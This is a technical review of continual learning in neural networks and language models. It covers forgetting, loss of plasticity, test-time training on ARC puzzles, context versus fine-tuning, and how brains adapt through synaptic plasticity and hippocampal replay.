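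A sparse update changes only a few weights. Here that would mean freezing w and training v alone. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their model has a large table of memory slots and reads only a few for any input. They updated only the slots that the new facts used much more than pretraining text did. The model's score on questions about older knowledge fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when they used a low-rank adapter and 89 per cent when they updated all the weights, for the same amount of new knowledge.

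The figure for the adapter matters because people often recommend adapters as protection against forgetting. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that adapters forget less than full fine-tuning but also learn less. A low rank restricts the directions in which a matrix can change, but those changes can still damage old skills. The surer protection is that people can remove the adapter.

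### Networks that stop learning

Besides forgetting old skills, a network can lose the ability to learn new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*. They used the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two categories apart. The network trained on one pair, was tested on new pictures from that pair, and then moved on to the next. It kept its inner weights throughout but got a fresh output layer for each task. Because each test covered only the current pair, forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score.

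Accuracy still fell, from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, according to the 2023 preprint of the paper. A linear network with no inner layers achieves about 77 per cent. Many units had stopped responding to any input, the weights had grown large, and the remaining units had become more redundant. In a second experiment, a network learned 100 categories of pictures, five categories at a time. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but by the end it was about 5 percentage points worse.

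Two remedies worked. One was to shrink all the weights slightly at every step. The other, which Dohare's team called continual backpropagation, resets a very small fraction of the least-used units to random values during training, and it kept the network learning through thousands of tasks. Random starting values evidently help a network learn, and ordinary training overwrites them.

These were small networks that began with random weights and learned their tasks strictly one after another. Language models start from broad pretraining and usually see their tasks mixed together, so the numbers don't carry over to them. Pretraining does seem to protect against forgetting. *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that large pretrained networks forgot much less than networks trained from random weights, and that the advantage grew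 with size. But *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that among language models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. The larger models also started out performing better, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Something like a loss of plasticity does occur in language models, though perhaps for a different reason. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two stages of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, one after training on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other after 3 trillion. After the same fine-tuning to follow instructions, the later stage scored over 2 per cent lower on several standard tests. They propose that long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive, so that although the model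 can still learn, an update of a given size damages more of what it already knew. It is hard to infer from a model this small whether the effect matters for the largest models of 2026.

### Why rewards tend to do less damage

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models kept more of their old abilities when they learned a new task by reinforcement learning than when they learned it equally well from demonstrations. The researchers trained copies of Qwen 2.5, an open model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and then tested them on unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and programming. A robot-control model gave the same result.

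They explain this by noting that most tasks have many good solutions. Reinforcement learning takes outputs the model already produces and makes the successful ones more common, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's original behavior. Demonstrations come from outside the model and may solve the task in a style it would hardly ever use, and training on them shifts its probabilities all the way to that style.

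The team measured this distance as the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after training, which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ. They computed it using only inputs from the new task. The distance accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96 per cent in a small artificial problem. In that problem, a network had to label pictures of even digits with any even digit, and odd ones with any odd digit, so there were many correct solutions. The researchers could work out which correct labels lay closest to the network's existing outputs, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the protection comes from staying close to the original model, and developers can get some of it without using rewards if they choose demonstrations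 with that in mind. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own outputs.

This is only partly good news for unfamiliar environments. The method causes little forgetting because it builds on what the model already does, but for the same reason it gets no signal when the model never succeeds. If even the nearest working solution is very different from what the model does now, any method that reaches it will have to change the model a lot.

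### Training on the puzzle in hand

Unlike the training discussed so far, test-time training happens while the model is in use. Researchers have tried it mostly on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a transformation, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and only an exact answer counts.

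Three pairs are very little to train on. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) made more exercises by hiding one pair at a time, using it as a question with a known answer and the other pairs as demonstrations. They multiplied these exercises by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids, and trained a new adapter for each puzzle. This training raised accuracy to as much as six times that of the same model without it. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53 per cent on the public validation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test.

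The winner of the 2025 contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2 worked in a similar way. NVARC scored 24.03 per cent on the private puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report. They credit test-time training with the top scores in both 2024 and 2025. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe what a released version of NVARC, with 4 billion weights, does with each puzzle:

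1. It attaches a new adapter of rank 256 and trains it once through 128 altered copies of the demonstrations (8 rotations and reflections, each in 16 colourings). This takes between 193 and 870 seconds on one graphics processor.
2. It shows the model the test grid in 16 altered views and searches for answers, following every sequence of cells whose total probability stays above 0.2.
3. It turns the candidate answers back to the original orientation and colours, and checks how probable each one is under 8 further views.
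4. It submits the two that come out best, since the rules allow two attempts.

Each new puzzle gets a new adapter, so the model loses what it learned from the last one, but one puzzle's rule cannot overwrite another's. The 2025 runner-up, the ARChitects (2025), also changed their earlier system to train separately for each puzzle. People also supplied the rotations and recolourings. Using them assumes that a rule remains valid when every grid is turned on its side, which is true of most ARC puzzles but would fail in a game where objects fall down.

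In a small test by Nguyen and Trinh, the NVARC model solved 2 of 30 artificial puzzles without per-puzzle training and 6 with it. On 18 inputs from the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it solved 2 without the training and 3 with it. Akyürek's team also found a gain from such training, but the counts here are too small to estimate its size.

Their larger experiments tested what to train on beforehand. The released model averaged 28.96 per cent on 120 hidden puzzles. Further fine-tuning on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles raised this to 31.72, and better use of the four processors raised it to 33.06. They also built 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules and used a program to check that each puzzle ruled out a set of similar rules. None of the models trained on these did better than the one trained on real puzzles. The artificial grids were larger, always had six colours and almost never kept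 the output size constant within a puzzle. The model learned to fit the artificial puzzles, but this didn't help it solve real ones.

A network can solve some puzzles without any earlier training. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, starts from random values for each puzzle, so nothing carries over from one puzzle to the next. It trains its 76,000 weights on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, looking for the shortest description of the grids on the principle that a short description is likely to have captured the rule. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Gradient steps can therefore extract a new rule from a handful of examples without drawing on previously learned tasks, although the network's designers built in some assumptions about grids.

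By late 2026, test-time training no longer looked like the obvious route to a high score. Nguyen and Trinh also ran two open reasoning models within the contest's limits of four graphics processors and twelve hours, without updating the models' weights on the puzzles. One, with 27 billion weights, scored 44.03 per cent after fine-tuning on 1,036 of its own correct solutions and, more importantly, better management of its reasoning time. The other, which has 125 billion weights but uses only 6 billion for each token, scored 56.67 per cent using a tool that checked its programs against the demonstrations. Both are much larger than NVARC's model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating weights, but it does show that a system can do well on new puzzles without test-time training.

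Scores in the contest results of 4 December 2026 were much higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles and that four teams passed 85 per cent. Entries run without internet access (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*), so no system could call on a larger model elsewhere. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" but does not describe Chen's method. Test-time adaptation can mean gradient steps, but it can also mean a search through programs or a long chain of reasoning. The jump from 24 to 91 per cent in a year is therefore strong evidence that machines can work out new rules of this kind, but it does little to show that they need weight updates to do so. Training on the narrow material can still achieve a lot in a small system. A network with 76 million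 weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard.

### Lessons that a model writes for itself

The software can make training exercises from a puzzle by hiding one of its pairs. A page of text has no such pairs, and training on the text alone achieves surprisingly little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, which introduced a method called SEAL. They asked the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 questions about short passages that it could not see. It answered 32.7 per cent correctly, and 33.5 per cent after fine-tuning on the passage itself. When the model first wrote a list of things that follow from the passage, and was then trained on the passage and the list together, it reached 39.7 per cent.

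SEAL trains the model to write better lists. The model reads a passage and proposes several lists, and the software trains a separate adapter on each list and tests each adapter on the questions. Lists that led to good answers become training examples, so the model learns to write more like them. After two rounds it answered 47 per cent of the questions, slightly more than the 46.3 per cent it reached with lists from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In a smaller trial, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own alterations and training settings for ARC puzzles. It solved 72.5 per cent, up from 20 per cent before it had learned to choose. But the researchers used only eight test puzzles, and they had picked ones that they knew test-time training could solve.

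SEAL depends on people more than its name suggests. They still supply the passages, decide when each update happens and provide the questions with known answers that the reward requires. In a new environment, the answers may be unknown. Each proposed list also takes 30 to 45 seconds to test. When the team applied successive updates and kept them all, performance on earlier passages declined. SEAL had learned to write lists that improve its results on the next test, and its reward did not penalize worse results on earlier ones.

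*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the gradient steps at the moment of use. It trains a second network to read a document and output the weights of an adapter in a single pass. Training adjusts this network until the original model gives similar answers with only the adapter as it does with the document in its context. The original model's weights stay frozen throughout. In effect, the second network learns to predict the fixed weight change that would have the same effect as the context, which Dherin's team had fitted separately for each case.

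In one test, the document was long filler text with a single fact hidden in it. Using the adapter, the model recalled the fact with near-perfect accuracy, even when the text was more than four times as long as its context window. On ordinary questions about documents, the method did better than training an adapter by gradient descent with limited compute, and it was much faster.

This kind of adapter lasts as long as the software keeps it attached, and removing it leaves the model undamaged. But the adapter loses part of the document because it only approximates the effect of having the text in view, and it is harder to check or correct than a file of notes. The compute-intensive training happens earlier, when the second network learns from a large collection of documents chosen by its developers. That network can then convert a page about a swapped controller into weights within moments,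 but somebody first has to find out that the buttons are swapped and write the page.

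## Which carries a model further into unfamiliar material, context or training?

Once someone has written the page about the swapped controller, a developer can put it in the model's context or train the model on it. The model gets the same information either way, but it may not be able to use it in the same ways. Several research teams have tested this by giving models new material both ways and asking questions that the material answers only indirectly.

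### Facts in reverse

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. One test used 3,600 examples about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model had to name the celebrity from the description, and the researchers scored it by comparing the probabilities it gave to the right name and three wrong ones. It was almost always right when all the examples were in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

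The training rule explains much of this. A sentence that starts with the name trains the model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. The training data also included a second group of celebrities, with names and descriptions in both orders. From those sentences the model learned which names come after descriptions, and it then chose those names for descriptions of other people, which pushed its score below chance. When the sentences are in the context, attention can match the description in the question to the same description earlier in the text and retrieve the name that goes with it.

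The team also built tests from nonsense words, so that pretraining could not supply the answers. In one, the model read that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to judge how dangerous glon are compared with femp. In another, it read that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. The model did better with context than with training in both tests, but the gap on the reversed comparisons was smaller than with the celebrities. The nonsense words may be the reason, since the in-context score also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with invented words. Context may therefore lose some of its advantage in very unfamiliar environments.

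The largest test described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with nonsense words in place of every noun, verb and adjective. The researchers showed the model only an eighth of the articles at a time, because it did worse with longer contexts, but context still did better than fine-tuning on reversals and chains of inference, as before. Fine-tuning alone beat chance on reversals here, probably because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answers. But when the only fact the articles gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to, context helped very little. The words were new, but the relations between them came from real animals and objects, so the test provides little evidence about learning new concepts.

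A preliminary experiment came closer to testing new rules. Lampinen's team invented a procedure, loosely modelled on differentiation in calculus, that turns *bˣ* into *xᵇ* and renames the sine function "meep". With only a few examples, the model applied the procedure better when it saw them in context than when it was fine-tuned on them. More examples hardly improved its performance in context but steadily improved its performance after fine-tuning.

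All of these results come from one model family, and none come from reasoning models. On some questions, including the chains of inference, a smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse in context than after fine-tuning.

### Putting the conclusions into the training data

Training on conclusions that a model has written down, as SEAL does, also helps with facts like these. Lampinen's team had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, then infer what followed from each document with the rest of the training set in its context. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences worked much better than fine-tuning on the text alone, and in many cases better than learning in context. The inferences state in the required form what the original text only implied, without adding outside information.

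*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) found the same gap with 75 invented news items and 375 questions. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) × *y*, and the model must then work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights usually answered correctly with the news in context and poorly after fine-tuning on it. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights struggled even with the news in context. The best remedy was to have the model write questions about each item, answer them with the item in context, and then train on the questions and answers without the item. In mathematics and coding, this brought the larger models almost up to their in-context scores.

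Leaving the news item out of the training text was essential. When Park and colleagues put it before each question, the models learned almost nothing. A model that can already read the answer in its context has almost no error left to learn from. Fine-tuning also sometimes made models worse at using the news when it was in their context, although longer training often reversed this.

### Strings without meaning

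In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on meaningless strings of symbols, generated by grammars written for the study. In one grammar, one part of a string can be either 3 1 or 1 2 3, another can be 6 5 or 6 4 5, and further rules arrange such parts into longer strings. Eighteen open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights received the same strings, either as fine-tuning data or in context, without instructions.

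The researchers then compared new strings from the grammar with strings they had altered in one place to break its rules. A model that has learned the grammar should assign higher probability to the correct ones. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random correct string above a random altered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in context, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Even when both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning scored higher in most models, and its lead grew as that number rose. In three models with about 7 billion weights, learning in context scored nearly as high.

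Ghosh and colleagues next changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the new version without first showing them any examples. Both methods did about equally well, but only did well when a single rule had changed. Because the models had no information about which rules had changed, this test measures how much of the old knowledge still applies rather than how well the models adapt.

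The choice of symbols also mattered. When the team wrote the same grammar in tokens that barely occur in pretraining data, in-context learning gave its worst results, while fine-tuning was much less affected. This agrees with the drop Lampinen's team saw with nonsense names.

### Why both results can be right

A new string from a known grammar has the same form as the training strings, so every gradient step trains the skill that the test measures, whereas a reversed fact has a form that was absent from training. Fine-tuning can therefore do better than learning in context on the strings and still do worse on the facts. The models also differed, as Ghosh's team used models of at most 13 billion weights without instruction training, and small models are often poor at using their context, as Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B was. Ghosh and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements partly to unequal comparisons,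 in which one method had more examples or a larger model, or fine-tuning stopped after a single pass through the data. Their own result for changed conditions did not hold on MNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs, where fine-tuning generalised better.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to put both methods on one scale. They measure how many bits a model saves when it encodes the right answers to new questions. Raising the probability of an answer from 1/8 to 1/2, for example, saves two bits. On average, for context and weights alike:

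saving = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

Information stored is what the context or the weights retain about the answer. Prior repair is the gain from learning what answers generally look like, and decoding loss is the information the model stores but fails to use. If all the material fits in the context window, none of it is lost, so fine-tuning can lead only by as much as the model fails to use its context. On this account, fine-tuning's lead on Ghosh's grammars shows how badly those models used the strings in their context, and better in-context learners should narrow it. Chlon and Huang compared context with fine-tuning on only one language model, GPT-2, from 2019. In a separate test on air pressure around wings, the better choice depended on the amount of data. With 128 designs, a model trained on them did better every time, but with 32, an in-context learner did better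 in two runs out of three.

Training can also make a model better at using its context. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), models received a dictionary, sample sentences and passages of grammar with each text to translate. On varieties of Romansh that were in the training data, supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. A Qwen model scored 0.60 with the first and 0.52 with the second. On languages from unrelated families that were not in the training data, reinforcement learning did better, but only with the reference material in context. Without it, all the models did much worse. The models trained by reinforcement learning had evidently become better at using a dictionary and a grammar, and that skill carried over to the new languages.

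### When the material keeps changing

In all these experiments, the new material arrives once. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) examines what happens when it arrives in stages, and sorts the changes along two axes, space and time. A change in space brings a new domain, such as biology after finance, while a change in time keeps the task the same but alters the facts or the data.

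The study compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, with its reasoning mode off:

- GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions after reviewing its mistakes, and ACE edits a playbook of advice.
- SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SDFT adds a pull towards the outputs of the model from the previous stage.
- GRPO is reinforcement learning from right and wrong answers. SDPO trains on pairs of the model's own better and worse answers.
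- Cartridges compresses material into a small trained attachment, and In-place TTT is a form of test-time training.

In the test of new domains, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40 per cent during the financial stage, but the score fell nearly to its starting level after the biology stage. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. SDFT learned more slowly, but it was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

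GEPA is fast because one new sentence in the instructions can change every answer. It can also delete any sentence that does not help with the current stage, because it selects instructions only by their score on that stage and never revisits old examples. Each domain required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so losing one line about format could reduce a domain's score to zero. Part of this weakness comes from the test's design, which carries one set of instructions from stage to stage. A harness that kept separate instructions for each domain could restore the old ones if it could identify the current domain.

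The test of changes in time used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and SDFT's fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Many of the "changes" were only reformatted entries, though. Once these were removed and nearly correct answers received partial credit, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it did not learn the changed ones either. Only SDPO and GRPO ended clearly above the starting level, both at about 0.22, with SDPO having started at 0.17. At least part of the apparent conflict between learning new facts and keeping old ones came from the noisy data.

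Slow drift was harder still. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting later years. GEPA had mostly added general advice about financial analysis, which did not help it pick out the lasting patterns. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from near 50 per cent to about 62 per cent. This is weak evidence of learning, because each year had only 50 test reports, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points for a single year.

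Notes did help when the task stayed the same and the model's own actions changed the situation. On three-step jobs in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its success rate on jobs of that length from zero to 40 per cent. On ten-step jobs, both models' success rates stayed close to zero.

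### Adapting the prompt and the weights together

Fast-Slow Training combines GEPA with reinforcement learning. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, treat the prompt as the part that should change quickly and the weights as the part that should change slowly. Their system alternates between the two:

1. The current model attempts problems from the next few training batches. A second language model reads the attempts, including any error messages, and proposes edits to the prompt.
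2. The system keeps up to eight prompts that do well on different problems.
3. The model attempts each problem several times under each of these prompts, and reinforcement learning updates its weights from the rewards.
4. After six updates, the system revises the prompts to suit the changed model.

On Qwen3-8B, this approach matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the steps, both for predicting the output of computer code and for checking claims against several documents. On mathematics, which was tested with a different version of the model, it needed about 70 per cent of the steps. Its projected final scores were also higher, at 47.4 per cent against 43.0 on code, 49.2 against 46.4 on mathematics and 25.0 against 17.3 on checking claims. At equal scores, the model had drifted up to 70 per cent less from the original, measured by KL divergence. On mathematics,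 however, drift did not fall, and almost all of the improvement was in the weights. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that the version used for mathematics was too poor at following instructions to benefit from better prompts.

The prompts are most useful when the model almost never succeeds. On an artificial task of finding a path between two points in a network, the untrained model scored close to zero. With reinforcement learning alone, the score stayed there for about 250 steps, because failed attempts all get the same reward. With Fast-Slow Training, it began to improve after about 50. A written comment can show where a path went wrong, and once a better prompt produces a few successes, reinforcement learning can learn from them.

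The smaller drift also left the model better able to learn the next task. After training on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone, the model learned almost nothing when it was then trained to check claims. After Fast-Slow Training on mathematics, it learned to check claims about as well as the original model did. In another run, the task changed every 200 steps, from checking claims to code and then to physics. During the code stage, the model gained 2.6 percentage points with reinforcement learning alone and 21.3 with Fast-Slow Training.

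Optimising a prompt once and then training the weights with it worked less well than alternating between the two. The first approach scored 19.3 per cent on checking claims, compared with 22.9 for the alternating method and 19.7 for reinforcement learning alone. In the alternating method, the prompts and weights had adapted to each other.

The extra prompt work made each step on the code task take about twice as long, so although Fast-Slow Training needed only a third as many steps, it cut the time by only about a third. GPT-5.2, which proposed the edits, was also much stronger than the model in training, so some of the improvement may come from its edits. On tasks outside the training domain and without the special prompts, Fast-Slow Training only matched reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence that a model can learn several tasks in a row with less damage, but they do not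 show that it can go further into unfamiliar material.

### Which method suits which change

Few studies directly compare context and training on a changing world. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) covers six real-world domains, but its first results include only methods that keep memory in the context or in notes. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests both context and training on news, software changes and personal histories, and reports systematic failures with both. In the table, "no evidence" means none of the studies in this section tested that combination.

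| Kind of change | Context or prompts | Weight updates | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts whose consequences matter | Usually better, except in small models | Weak on the plain text, strong with added inferences | No evidence |
| A new pattern with many examples | Weaker in most models up to 13 billion weights | Best | No evidence |
| A pattern whose rules then change, without new examples | Works only for the smallest change | Works only for the smallest change | No evidence |
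| An unseen language with a dictionary and grammar | Needed | Poor without the reference material | Best, if training rewards good use of the material |
| Several new domains in a row | Fast, but later stages overwrite earlier ones | SDFT is slower and keeps more | Fast, with less damage to later learning |
| Changed facts among stable ones | Unclear, because the best results come from noisy data | Small gains with GRPO and SDPO | No evidence |
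| Slow, noisy drift | Worse on later years | Weak evidence for SDFT | No evidence |
| New concepts, senses or means of action | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

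## How does a brain adjust to a changed world?

None of the studies that compared context with training gave a model a new sense or a new means of action. Neuroscientists have come close to doing both with people and animals. They have made people see the world upside down, programmed a robot to push against a reaching hand, and connected the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Some subjects adjusted within hours or days, while others never did.

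A brain consists of neurons, cells that send each other brief electrical pulses across connections called synapses. The stronger the synapse, the more a pulse from one neuron affects the next. A brain can adjust by changing its activity or its synapses, and over generations evolution changes the genes that guide how brains grow.

| What changes | What it stores | What triggers the change | Timescale |
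|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing activity (working memory) | Whatever matters now, such as the rule in force | A new input or result | Seconds |
| Synapses in the hippocampus | Single events and places | One experience | Forms in seconds, may last for years |
| Synapses in the neocortex | Skills, categories and general knowledge | Repetition, including replay | Days to years |
| Genes | Senses, instincts and ways of learning | Differences in survival and reproduction | Many generations |

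### Activity, synapses and surprise

Working memory can last without any change in the synapses. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) describes networks with a continuous range of stable states. An input moves the network into one of these states, where it stays until another input moves it. Such a network seems to hold the eyes still. After a brief command moves them, neurons settle at a new firing rate that keeps the eyes in their new position. A similar network could add up the rewards from recent choices and so change an animal's behaviour for as long as the activity continues, much as context changes a language model's output while its weights stay fixed.

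Some synaptic changes fade within a second, while others begin within minutes and last for days or longer. The best-known rule for these changes, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is that a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides repeatedly fire together. Under this rule, the strengthening doesn't depend on whether the animal's behaviour did any good.

Neuromodulators can supply that measure. These are chemicals, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, that small groups of neurons release across large parts of the brain. In monkeys, dopamine neurons fire more when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, they respond to the light instead, and if the juice fails to come, their firing drops below its normal rate. The signal resembles a prediction error, δ = r − V, where r is the reward and V is the reward the animal expected. In a simple model, a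 synapse's strength changes by ηeδ, where η is again the learning rate and e is a trace of the synapse's recent activity.

Suppose a lever has always paid a reward of 1 and suddenly stops paying. The first prediction error is −1. If each press corrects a fifth of the error, the expected reward falls to 0.8, then 0.64, and reaches about 0.11 after ten presses. An animal that immediately recognised the change could drop the old expectation sooner. Some theorists think noradrenaline, which rises with surprising events, helps by making the brain rely less on what it has learned. The evidence for this is less settled than it is for dopamine.

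### Learning from a single experience

Hebb's rule has difficulty explaining how an animal remembers something that happened once. As *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* points out, standard versions of the rule work over milliseconds, while natural behaviour unfolds over seconds or minutes. They also need repetition. Researchers found a faster mechanism in the hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain where "place cells" fire when an animal is in a particular spot. They call it behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, and it can give a cell a new place in a single pass:

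1. As a mouse runs along a track, place cells in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, fire one after another. Their synapses onto a cell in the next part, CA1, keep a trace of this activity for several seconds.
2. Input from a neighbouring region, the entorhinal cortex, sets off a plateau potential in the CA1 cell, an electrical discharge much longer than an ordinary pulse.
3. The plateau converts the traces into lasting changes. It strengthens synapses that were active within a few seconds of it, before or after.
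4. On the next lap, the CA1 cell fires near the same spot.

*Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) presents a mathematical model of these traces and of the signal that makes them permanent. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* (2023), Fan, Kim and colleagues tested cause and effect by using light to activate single CA1 cells while mice were at chosen places in a virtual world. The cells went on to represent those places.

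The same mechanism may store more than places, since *Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity in the hippocampus creates non-spatial representations during learning* reports that it is involved in other kinds of memory. One-shot learning also happens outside the hippocampus. *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning* reports that the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals let a few pulses strengthen a synapse in the striatum, a region involved in actions and habits.

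Learning this fast makes memories easy to overwrite. *The calcitron* notes that if a second plateau occurs while the mouse is at a nearby spot, the cell's preferred place can move there, and the first association is lost.

### Why a brain needs a fast store and a slow one

Learning quickly also makes estimates unreliable. Suppose a bush has food on 70 per cent of days, and after each visit an animal moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards that day's result, counting food as 1 and none as 0. With α = 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.26. With α = 0.02, it settles to within about 0.05. But if the bush's rate then falls to 20 per cent, an animal with α = 0.5 closes half the gap after one visit on average, while one with α = 0.02 needs about 34 visits. No single value of α gives both a quick response and a steady estimate.

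In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, in which mammals solve a broader version of this problem with two memory stores. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* summarises how the two differ. The hippocampus quickly records each event in its own pattern of neurons, so the memory of today's parking space doesn't blend with yesterday's. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns. The overlap lets knowledge about robins help with learning about sparrows, but rapid learning about one thing would damage knowledge of others, as happens in artificial networks.

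In one of the 1995 simulations, a network that knew about several birds and fish was taught that a penguin is a bird that swims but can't fly. Training on the penguin alone disrupted what the network knew about the other animals. When the training mixed the penguin with the other animals, the network learned more slowly but avoided most of the damage. An animal's hippocampus can provide a similar mix by replaying old experiences between new ones, even though the animal can't arrange for the old ones to happen again.

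Replay may be how the hippocampus trains the cortex. While an animal rests or sleeps, its place cells fire again in the order of an earlier run, or in reverse. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* reports that replay runs at about 20 times the original speed in the hippocampus and 5 to 10 times in the cortex, so the hippocampus can replay a ten-second run in half a second. In the model from *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, each replay serves as another training example. The hippocampus restores the pattern of activity from an experience, and cortical neurons learn to produce one part of it from the rest, such as the word "bird" from wings and flight. The cortex gradually builds its own version of the memory rather than receiving a copy from the hippocampus.

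People with damage to the hippocampus have trouble forming new memories and retrieving recent ones, but their older memories often survive, as one would expect if the cortex had already learned those. But the division of work between the hippocampus and the cortex isn't as neat as the original theory suggests. People can learn the structure of a set of events within minutes, and the hippocampus seems to help, although the theory gave that work to the cortex. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* adds that processes inside single cells and single regions also stabilise memories. In a 2016 update of the theory, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland allowed for faster learning in the cortex when new material fits what a person already knows, and for replay that favours important experiences over common ones.

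### Mice in a maze, and rules that change without notice

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave mice free access to a dark maze for a night, without training or handling them. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, with a water port at one of the dead ends. All ten thirsty mice found the water within about 33 minutes. The direct route required six correct choices, each among three options, so a mouse choosing at random would take it once in 729 attempts. After about ten drinks the mice took this route efficiently, and late in the night about three-quarters of their trips to the water had no wrong turn.

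The mice learned the way out even faster. Most made no mistakes the first time they ran from a dead end back to the exit. To check whether the mice were following a scent trail to the water, Rosenberg's team rotated the maze 180 degrees. Three of the four mice they tested still went to the water first, and the fourth visited the place where the trail would have led once.

At least five of the ten thirsty mice improved in sudden steps. One found the water after 75 seconds. After 23 minutes it began collecting water five times as often, and more than 11 minutes later its long, direct runs from distant parts of the maze became five times as frequent. Averaging the animals would hide such steps, because the average rises smoothly if each animal improves abruptly at a different time.

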